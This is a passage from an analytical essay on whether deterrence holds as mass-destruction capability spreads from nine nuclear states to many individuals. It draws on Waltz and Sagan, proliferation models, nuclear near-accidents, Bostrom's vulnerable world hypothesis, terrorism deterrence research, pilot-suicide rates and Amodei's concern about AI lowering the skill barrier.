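That answer explains why an early owner might hesitate, but not why a later attack would succeed against many systems of similar strength. Such an attack would require the technology to be strongly offence-dominant, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. One critic thought biotechnology came close and doubted that other fields did. Defenders would also have capable AI, which could search for hidden factories and warn its owners where a race was heading. The argument's proponent thought this might work, but only if everybody were watched all the time, and that a handful of government-controlled systems could coexist for a while. He also thought that deliberately restoring mutual assured destruction might be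 a workable strategy. This would mean ensuring that no AI, however clever, could strike first and leave its owner safe.

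## What the spread of nuclear weapons among states shows

No one has tested the effect of giving many individuals weapons of mass destruction. The closest real test of whether adding deterrers makes everyone safer is the spread of nuclear weapons from one state in 1945 to nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. No state has used one in war since Nagasaki. Political scientists have long argued about whether deterrence or luck explains this, and whether a tenth or a twentieth nuclear state would make war less likely.

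### Waltz and Sagan

The best-known optimist, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that states usually go to war because they miscalculate. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both thought their forces about equal. When both states have nuclear weapons, a leader only needs to estimate how many cities he might lose, not who would win, and the difference between two and ten hardly matters. Waltz added that a state with a nuclear deterrent does not need extra territory as a buffer, which removes an old motive for conquest.

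Critics worried that the next nuclear states would be unstable, or bitter enemies. Waltz replied that a bomb programme takes years of steady administrative work, which governments in danger of falling rarely manage. A nuclear state might still collapse later, but he could not see what the factions in a civil war would aim the weapons at. He also argued that nuclear weapons had made the Soviet Union and China careful with each other, despite their hostility and long shared border. A post on Good Authority, a political science site, gives another example that optimists use. Both superpowers considered attacking China to stop Mao from getting the bomb, but China's foreign policy arguably became less disruptive once he had it.

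Two of Waltz's premises limit how far his argument extends. First, he was writing about a slow spread, eventually to "ten or twelve or eighteen" states, and he called the slowness fortunate because rapid change is unsettling. Second, he credited much of the post-war peace to the existence of only two great powers, each of which knew who threatened it and who had to respond. With many powers, he thought, nobody is sure who is a danger to whom. He did not expect a few small arsenals to end the two-power system, but arming everyone would, and by his own reasoning that would remove one of the two things that had kept the peace.

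Scott Sagan accepted that nuclear war would be irrational and doubted that this was enough to prevent it. Large military organizations look after the weapons, and Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a book in which he and Waltz debated, held that such organizations do not behave like one sensible person. They follow routines, settle for the first acceptable option, and lose sight of the overall aim while chasing some narrow measure of success. Their units also compete with each other. Sagan asked whether organizations like these would meet three requirements of stable deterrence:

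- No state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons.
- Each state's forces can survive an attack and retaliate.
- Nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without authority.

Sagan thought military officers were more likely than civilians to favor fighting now if they expect a war later. He attributed this to their training, which focuses on the military side of a problem, their preference for offensive plans, and their habit of leaving the post-war world to politicians. Strong civilian control can restrain them, but many states that want nuclear weapons have military rulers, or civilian rulers who fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty. Sagan drew much of his evidence from the United States because it was a hard test of his theory. If its professional military had these problems under firm civilian control, he expected other militaries to have worse ones.

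States have repeatedly attacked nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten such strikes, including several on peaceful programmes under international inspection. Waltz had conceded that an attack might look tempting at this stage, since the target cannot yet retaliate with a nuclear weapon, but he expected the difficulty of destroying a programme completely to deter most potential attackers.

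Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This describes the stakes well but does not settle who is right about the odds. A world with fewer nuclear weapons might also have had more conventional wars.

### Two ways of modelling the spread

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state may turn nuclear, but that fear of retaliation makes this unlikely when both have the weapons. Under these assumptions, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear rises at first, then falls to zero when every state has them.

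Counting pairs of states explains the hump. If *n* of the 193 states have the bomb, there are *n*(193 − *n*) mixed pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 nuclear pairs.

| Nuclear states | Mixed pairs | Nuclear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 382 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,656 | 36 |
| 50 | 7,150 | 1,225 |
| 97 | 9,312 | 4,656 |
| 150 | 6,450 | 11,175 |
| 193 | 0 | 18,528 |

If the only dangerous pairs of states are those in which one has the bomb and the other doesn't, danger peaks when about half of all states have it, then falls to zero as the rest acquire it. Even on this optimistic view, the world would first have to get through a long and dangerous middle period.

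The happy ending depends on treating "unlikely" as "impossible". Suppose that every pair is equally likely to quarrel, and that a mixed pair has a yearly chance *a* of a nuclear conflict and a nuclear pair a smaller chance *e*. Arming all 193 states is then safer than stopping at nine only if 18,528*e* is less than 1,656*a* + 36*e*, which means that *e* must be below about one eleventh of *a*. Deterrence might be that good. But in a town of 10,000 people where nine have the weapon, the same sum requires *e* to be below about 1/556 of *a*. The larger the population, the closer to perfect deterrence has to be. (Most people in a town never quarrel with each other, so the true requirement is looser than this, though it still tightens as the number of possible quarrels grows.)

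In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito considered wars that somebody chooses separately from wars that start by accident. A new nuclear state can make a chosen war less likely, much as bystanders can restrain the players in a truel. But a threat of punishment has no effect on a faulty computer, and each new arsenal is one more place where an accident can happen.

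A rough formula shows how the two effects compete. Let each of *n* nuclear states have a small yearly chance *d* of starting a nuclear war on purpose and *a* of starting one by accident. The total yearly chance is then about

*n*(*d* + *a*).

When a tenth state joins nine others, the accidental part rises by a ninth. The deliberate part falls only if the newcomer reduces every state's *d* by more than 10 per cent. If the two parts were equal at first, *d* would have to fall by more than 20 per cent for the total to fall.

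A model must therefore specify how much more careful each state would become as more states acquired nuclear weapons. Brito and Intriligator (1996) made this point in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, and added that most models in economics and political science cannot do this. They advised caution about the whole formal debate and thought that accident or inadvertence was probably the largest part of the risk.

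### What the record of wars can show

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more common when only one side had them. When both did, the odds of war dropped steeply, although the study also found signs of more risk-taking in smaller disputes. Strategists call this pattern the stability-instability paradox, in which two states that feel safe from all-out war may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

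According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. When they repeated the analysis, they found that a computational error had inflated the effect (Bell and Miller, 2013). Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely than others to go to war, and not significantly more or less prone to small clashes.

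The result is delicate because wars are rare and the data include few observations of nuclear pairs. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) gives the counts from Rauchhaus's data, in which each observation is one pair of states at one time. There were 805 observations of nuclear pairs, with no wars, and 454,814 of other pairs, with 62 wars. At the rate of the other pairs, 805 observations would produce about 0.11 wars, so even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no wars between nuclear pairs. A single war would have made the war rate for nuclear pairs about nine times that of other pairs, and some datasets do count the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 as a war.

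Standard statistical methods also fail when one group has no events, because the best-fitting effect is infinite. A common repair amounts, in the simplest case, to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Here it gives nuclear pairs half a war in 806 observations, and Beiser-McGrath shows that they then appear more likely to fight than other pairs. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, had already warned that this repair often adds too much information that did not come from the data. Whether nuclear pairs appear more or less likely to fight each other therefore depends heavily on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

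Nuclear pairs also differ from other pairs in ways unrelated to the bomb. Many are far apart or allied, and war between great powers was very destructive even with conventional weapons. John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have been frightening enough to deter another major war without nuclear weapons. But the comparison group includes many pairs like Bolivia and Nepal, which have neither the means nor any reason to fight each other, so it may understate how many wars the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without nuclear weapons.

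Evidence about attacks on a nuclear state by any opponent is somewhat firmer. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, though nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in pairs with one nuclear state, apparently because a state's interests expand once it has the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) reanalysed this result and traced it largely to their use of every pair of states in the world and to how they pooled the data. With other methods, the emboldening effect was not robust, but nuclear states were less likely to be the targets of military disputes.

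States can also fight indirectly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found them significantly more common between pairs of nuclear-armed states. If this is right, some of the peace that earlier studies measured was a shift from direct to indirect fighting.

The long absence of great-power war may not mean much by itself. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, says the idea that this peace will last is "not on very firm statistical grounds". A reasonable reading of all this work is that the bomb gives its owner some protection, but nobody has shown that two owners will never fight.

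### Near-accidents

Accidents are the part of the risk that deterrence cannot reduce, and the nuclear states have had some alarming ones.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

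On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

Newer nuclear states have had accidents too. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance.

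Optimists can fairly say that each time somebody caught the error or the other side kept calm. Pessimists can say that safety depended on one man having a car and another having a hunch. The record helps somewhat in choosing between these views. The nine states have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, and no accident has yet caused a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war. The yearly chance of such a failure could still be as high as 0.6 per cent per state, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 500 years. The true figure may be far lower, but the record cannot quite exclude a rate of 0.6 per cent, which across nine states would mean roughly a one in twenty chance of disaster every year.

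For a million holders, a failure rate a thousand times lower than that would still mean about six failures a year. Nuclear states also have guards, locks and rules requiring two people to act together. A private individual would have none of the rival departments or ambitious generals that worried Sagan, but he would also have nobody to step in and stop a mistaken attack.

### Why the bomb stopped at nine

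In the early 1980s, some analysts expected 20 to 30 new nuclear states by the end of the century. Far fewer appeared, but not because the rest did not know how to design a bomb.

The evidence for this is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, hired young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. Three took part in all. When they wanted the result of a test they couldn't run, they described it on paper and the laboratory's staff told them what would happen. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged would probably have worked.

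The experiment had limits. The physicists were able and had several years of training, and a real newcomer would not have had weapons experts supplying test results. Most importantly, they never had to obtain fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that releases the energy. Making that material is an industrial job. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first bombs, spent more than four fifths of its money on the sites that produced it and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The plants are large and need specialized equipment that few firms sell, and inspectors and satellites can look for them. The material can also carry traces of where it came from.

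More states succeed in building a bomb when other countries supply some of the industry it requires. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. States that received civilian help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat.

Scarcity is only part of the explanation, because dozens of countries with the necessary industry never built a bomb. Kincade thinks domestic decisions about money, internal politics and generational change matter at least as much as suppliers' controls. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. A state that renounces the bomb can also make a treaty, accept inspectors and rely on an ally's arsenal for protection, but a private person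 deciding alone has no obvious equivalent to any of these.

In *Who Will Have the Bomb?*, Schelling (1984) trusted inhibitions against using nuclear weapons more than inhibitions against owning them. A government willing to use nuclear weapons and able to get them would get them. He also thought national governments were the organizations most likely to commit nuclear terrorism, since deterrence is itself a kind of passive terrorism on a grand scale.

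Schelling worried less about small groups than one might expect. Many terrorists of his day had, he wrote, "more passion than perseverance". A group with the brains, money, teamwork and discipline to build a bomb would have plenty of time to think about what to do with it, and might discover that such a terrible threat is awkward to use. Patience does not guarantee restraint. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Still, Schelling's point and Waltz's remark about unstable governments lead to the same conclusion. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, so those who succeed tend to be organized and patient, and to have a lot they would hate to lose. A weapon that one angry person could make in a weekend would not be limited to such people.

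### From nine governments to millions of people

The conditions for mutual deterrence mostly hold among the nine nuclear-armed states, though unevenly. Nine states form only 36 pairs, and each government can study the states it fears. A million holders would form about 500 billion pairs, and no holder could study more than a tiny fraction of the others.

A nuclear state that was attacked would probably know who had done it, since the list of suspects would be short even if the bomb had been smuggled in. If millions of people could cause mass harm, the list could include the victim's neighbours and anyone who had passed through town.

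All nine nuclear-armed governments have something to lose. Even a cruel and reckless ruler usually wants to stay in power, which is enough for Waltz's argument because he assumes only that leaders care about what they could lose. Private individuals vary much more, and some already plan to die.

Retaliation after an attack is already less certain among the nine nuclear states than it was between the superpowers, because a new nuclear state may have only a handful of weapons at sites its enemy knows. Bell and Miller cite Vipin Narang's argument that the protection a state gets from nuclear weapons depends on how it arranges its forces, not only on having the bomb. An individual is more exposed than any state, because one bullet can kill the only person able to order retaliation.

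Control is the weakest condition even among governments, as the bear incident in Duluth showed. Sagan advised the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with small arsenals, warheads stored apart from their missiles, and civilians in charge of them. Each measure keeps someone who wants to use a weapon from being able to do so at once. A private holder has no such safeguard and has to stay sober and sane for life, while always keeping the weapon away from children.

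Nine holders are too few to show whether a small share of people can't be deterred. Suppose that one person in a thousand would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Nine people picked at random would include no such person 99 per cent of the time, and they might live in peace for decades and credit deterrence for it. A million people would include about a thousand such people. The nine nuclear states were also not picked at random, since each had to build an industry and keep a government together for years before it had a weapon.

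## People whom the threat of retaliation does not stop

Nuclear bombs have stayed in the hands of governments because only a large industry can produce the material for them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

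### Easy nukes

Bostrom's story starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, and on the walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version he also realizes that a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery.

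Szilard wants to keep this secret. But he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if they all agree, the progress of physics will soon bring the discovery within reach of any inventive science student. So he recruits Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt of the danger. (The two men did write to Roosevelt in real life, and the American government eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could.)

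Suppose Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the people who lost their jobs wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out and tell colleagues to show that they know. Someone publishes it to protest the ban. Spies carry it abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway.

In Bostrom's scenario, the government could try to remove the bomb's ingredients instead, but it cannot do without metal. It can ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of old glass lie all over the landscape, and some people hide their batteries before the police arrive. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who are merely curious blow up many cities. In the optimistic ending, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant police raids, and anyone caught with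 banned materials may be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed too far for anyone to build a bomb.

Punishment in this story is about as harsh as it could be, but the cities are still destroyed. Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police caught every attacker. His argument therefore depends on how many people would attack anyway and what they want.

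### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom uses the story to introduce a general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has first left its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

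- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, especially when countries think their security is at stake.
- People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

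He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The first two features are easy to accept, because even well-run states fail to prevent every murder and decades of effort have not rid the world of nuclear weapons. It is less obvious that a weapon this accessible could exist, or that enough people would use it.

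The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) deals mainly with whether there could be a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple, cheap and immensely destructive discovery. The energy needed for great destruction is inexpensive. A kiloton of explosive power is a little over four trillion joules, which would cost about $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. A large American nuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton, including its development. The obstacle to making such a bomb is the fissile material, which a new discovery could make easier to produce.

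Another hope is that if such a recipe were possible, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways in which matter can be arranged, whereas a person who understands the science can search where the danger is likely to be. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole planet alight. They would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then it would be trivial to do. (Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

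This example shows that a long, uneventful past is weak evidence of safety. It does not show that anything similar will happen on Earth, and Nielsen also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He adds that the danger does not depend on physics alone. The same discovery could ruin one society and only inconvenience another, because the harm also depends on protections such as people's existing immunity to a germ or a town's fire brigade.

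The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thinks that if anybody could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would certainly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could use that year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

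If each weapon destroys one city, hundreds of people would have to use one to bring down civilization, but they wouldn't have to cooperate or even know about each other. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He gives no data for this figure, only a comparison with malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, and he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. Even if the figure is much too high, many cities could still be destroyed. Four hundred people who each destroyed one would be only one in 20 million of the world's population.

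### Why the threat fails

An attack is worthwhile when the probability of retaliation, *R*, is below the deterrence threshold, *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the attacker's gain and *C* is the loss from punishment. The threat of retaliation can fail because *R* or *C* is too low, because *B* is too high, or because the harm happens without anyone deciding to attack.

People who want to die lose little by dying or going to prison, so *C* is close to zero and even near-certain retaliation may not deter them. After a light aircraft crashed into Beijing's tallest building on 26 June 2026, the Chinese authorities concluded that the pilot had had suicidal thoughts, according to Aviation Week's *Light Aircraft's Beijing Skyscraper Crash Blamed On 'Personal Reasons'* (2026). Threatening his life would have been pointless. But people who want to die may still care about their families, their reputations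 or a cause.

Others value the destruction itself. If *B* rises from 1 to 9,900 while *C* stays at 99, the deterrence threshold rises from 1 to 99 per cent. Someone who wanted revenge still has it after being caught, so even certain punishment may not deter them.

Some people misjudge the risk. Suppose a man's deterrence threshold is 1 per cent and the true chance of retaliation is 50 per cent. If he is sure that he is too clever to get caught, and puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, he attacks anyway. Somebody who is drunk, enraged or deluded may also attack, without thinking about the chance of retaliation. Most of these people are not undeterrable actors in the strict sense, since a clearer threat, or time to sober up or calm down, might change their minds.

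Finally, some people would cause harm by accident, without weighing *B* against *C*. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, suspects that far more people could cause a global disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose. Professionals in closely regulated laboratories already make serious mistakes. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Torres asks what would happen if hundreds of millions of hobbyists handled germs with almost no oversight. The threat of a fine or prison may make people more careful, but threatening military retaliation may do harm, because a victim could mistake an accident for an attack.

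Bostrom's extortionist belongs to none of these groups. He wants money and wants to live to spend it, so the threat of retaliation should deter him as long as someone can trace the bomb. It would probably also deter many people who are only curious. Many of those who blow up cities in the easy-nukes story may therefore be deterrable, and the apocalyptic residual is probably much smaller than the number of people who would misuse such a weapon if they thought they could get away with it.

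### Threats that may still work on terrorists

After the attacks of September 2001, many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence was useless against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) answers the three usual arguments for this view: that terrorists are irrational, that many are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" at which to strike back.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorist groups are generally rational enough to be deterred. These groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that advance them, and when it suits them they cooperate with groups whose beliefs they reject. Deterrence needs only some sensitivity to costs and benefits, which is much less than perfect rationality. Trager and Zagorcheva say this claim about groups need not hold for every member.

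Attackers who are willing to die are harder to deter, but a large attack also depends on financiers, organizers, suppliers and sometimes a friendly government, and many of them have money, freedom or power to lose. A government that regularly hunts down financiers after an attack may deter others from funding the next one.

Threats may deter even a person who is willing to die if they come early, when success is still uncertain. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that people give up when the expected punishment outweighs the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose a plotter values success at 100 and would count punishment as a loss of 60. When the plan is only an idea with a 5 per cent chance of working, it is worth 5, so a 10 per cent chance of punishment, an expected loss of 6, is enough to stop it. On the day of the attack, with a 90 per cent chance of success,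 the plan is worth 90, and even certain punishment will not stop it. The preparations for September 2001 took about five years, so a threat might have worked at many stages.

A threat to their cause may deter even the most committed groups. Most of the 42 foreign groups on the US government's list at the time cared mainly about a local conflict, where a powerful state could help the other side win without finding any of the group's members. In the Philippines, the American and Philippine governments met some of the demands of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and threatened to withdraw these concessions if the group helped al-Qaida. A group may also keep its attacks small because a very large one could provoke a response that would end its campaign. This is some reason to think a group with a weapon that could destroy a city might hesitate to use it.

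This kind of deterrence is a bargain, so the deterring state must have something to offer in return for restraint. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible if the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed. Someone who wants civilization to end has preferences almost exactly opposed to everyone else's, and any offer that would satisfy him would be unacceptable to the rest of the world.

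Another objection is moral. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that the United States could in principle deter members of terrorist networks, but that its "humanity, civility, and idealism" make it unwilling to use the brutality that harsh enough threats would require. Jimmy Carter had the same problem with nuclear retaliation, on a larger scale. The evidence is also thin. A review by the research firm NSI (2024) describes the literature on deterring terrorism as fairly limited and little more than two decades old, while scholars have studied deterrence between states since the 1940s.

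Even if Trager and Zagorcheva are right about groups, very little of their argument applies to a lone person who can cause mass harm with some glass and a battery. He has no financier or sponsor to frighten, his preparations may take an afternoon, and he may not have a cause.

### Who would press the button

The number of people whom threats can't deter depends on what the weapon does. Torres imagines a world full of "doomsday buttons" that any citizen could press, and asks who would press one. That person would have to place little value on their own survival and want everyone else to die. This rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and so need it to survive. Even a suicide bomber usually intends his death to help his own people.

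Some religious sects come closer to seeking everyone's death, including their own. In 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves, expecting to board a spacecraft they believed was following a comet, but they attacked nobody else. Aum Shinrikyo hoped that its nerve gas attack in Tokyo would help bring on a world war. The attack killed 12 to 14 people, depending on the count, and sickened thousands. But Aum taught that its own followers would be among the survivors, so it probably would not have wanted a weapon that killed everyone. Torres knows of no notable group that has set out to destroy both itself and the rest of humanity.

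Individuals are harder to rule out. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 killed 13 people and then themselves. They had also planted propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, but the bombs failed to go off. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button. This is a guess, because hating a school is different from hating humanity. Torres also names people who might have ended industrial civilization without wanting everyone dead, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs to scientists and airline executives in a campaign against modern technology.

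Torres chose these cases because they were extreme, so they show that the motives exist but give little indication of how common those motives are. Asking people directly does not help much either. In an analysis of survey answers from more than 37,000 people, over 16 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too, but almost none of them will ever kill anyone.

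Counts of actual attacks give much lower figures. Trager and Zagorcheva, using data collected by the political scientist Robert Pape, count 174 suicide attacks worldwide from 2000 to 2003. The world then had about 6.2 billion people, so there were roughly seven attacks per billion people per year. The attackers had to find a weapon first, usually with the help of an organization, so this rate may be far too low for a world in which everyone already has a weapon.

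### Airline pilots

Airline pilots already have the means to cause mass harm. Every working day, a pilot could kill a hundred or more people by crashing the plane, and no threat of punishment can deter one who intends to die too. Pilots are also carefully selected, have regular medical checks, and have worked hard for their careers.

*From Flydubai To Germanwings* (Shrivastav, 2026) lists several cases in which a member of an aircrew apparently tried to crash an airliner. The crashes of SilkAir 185 in 1997, EgyptAir 990 in 1999 and Germanwings 9525 in 2015 killed everyone on board, although officials disagreed about the cause of the first two. Other crashes between 1994 and 2023 that investigators concluded or suspected a pilot had caused deliberately bring the total to about seven. If an average of 200,000 airline pilots were working over those 30 years, or six million pilot-years, the rate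 is between 0.5 and 1.2 deliberate crashes per million pilots per year.

The table applies these rates to six billion adults, each with an equally convenient way to kill a large number of people.

| Source of the rate | Acts per million people per year | Acts per year among six billion adults |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attacks, 2000–2003 | 0.007 | about 40 |
| Airline crashes, counting three | 0.5 | about 3,000 |
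| Airline crashes, counting seven | 1.2 | about 7,000 |

The pilots' rate roughly matches Bostrom's guess of more than one person in a million. But it is based on only a handful of events, and for several reasons it might not apply to other people and weapons.

The rate for the general public could be higher. Airlines turn away or ground many people who are seriously ill or unstable, but a world in which everyone was armed would include all of them. A second person in the cockpit can also step in, while a person alone at home with a weapon would have no one there to intervene. According to the Associated Press article *Why a co-pilot attacked the captain of an Israel-bound flight remains unknown* (2026), a co-pilot stabbed the captain of a flight to Israel and the plane plunged, but others on board landed it in Saudi Arabia. Investigators did not yet know his motive.

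It could also be lower, because a pilot who crashes an airliner may mainly want to die, rather than to kill the passengers. Destroying a city means deliberately killing huge numbers of strangers, which many suicidal people would surely refuse to do. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review, cites a survey in which 4.1 per cent of airline pilots had thought about harming themselves or being better off dead in the previous two weeks. Among 200,000 pilots, that would be about 8,200 people at any one time, yet a deliberate airliner crash happens only once every four to ten years.

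Private flying shows a similar pattern. The same review attributes 24 of the 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012 (0.33 per cent) to pilot suicide. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* examined nine later American cases, in which only one passenger died. Private pilots often fly alone, though, so some of these men may have had no opportunity to kill a passenger.

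The rate can also change, since people may copy what they see in the news. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that in the year after 11 September 2001, a fatal crash in the United States was 3.68 times as likely to be a suicide as before. By the third year the figure was close to normal. Only four pilots killed themselves this way in the first year, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence after the Germanwings crash is weaker. Suicides made up 3 of 454 fatal accidents in the two years after it and 6 of 1,292 in the five years before, a difference that could easily be chance. Bostrom expects that if one person destroyed a city, the idea would occur to others everywhere.

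These figures leave the rate uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred. The difference between 40 attacks a year and 7,000 would matter enormously if each attack killed a few people, but much less if each destroyed a city, because civilization could not withstand even 40 such attacks a year for long. If a weapon could kill everyone, one user would be enough. The airline figures are hardly relevant to that case, since none of those pilots was trying to end the human race.

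### Skill and the wish to kill

Even if thousands of people are willing to commit mass murder, few have killed on a very large scale, partly because the necessary weapons have been hard to make. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons had usually needed large-scale work. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put comparable power within reach of small groups and individuals.

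Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the ability and the motive to kill many people may even be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill as many people as possible can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a biological weapon.

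Suppose that in a population of one million, 1,000 people have the skill to make a terrible weapon and 100 have the wish to use one. If the skill and the wish are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. It is lower if skilled people are less likely than others to have the wish. If a new tool then gives everyone the skill, all 100 people who have the wish can act on it. The expected number of dangerous people rises at least a thousandfold, even though no one has become more violent.

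Amodei names several exceptions. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for Aum Shinrikyo and failed. Many terrorists have also been fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that skill and the wish to kill rarely occur in the same person. Amodei replies that when an attack is difficult, the people who succeed are capable almost by definition, even if most people who would like to attack are not. School shootings need little skill, and most people who commit them are not experts at anything.

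Amodei worries that AI could give the skill to cause mass harm to people who already have the motive. A sufficiently capable system could guide an average person through months of difficult work and help when something went wrong, much as phone support helps a customer fix a computer. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process. AI systems have become considerably more capable since then.

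Amodei thinks the best objection is that people may not use the means of mass harm available to them. Most would-be mass killers are disturbed and unpredictable. A disease may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not appeal to someone who fantasizes about being a soldier. Few such people have the patience for months of careful laboratory work, and Schelling thought much the same of the terrorists of his own day.

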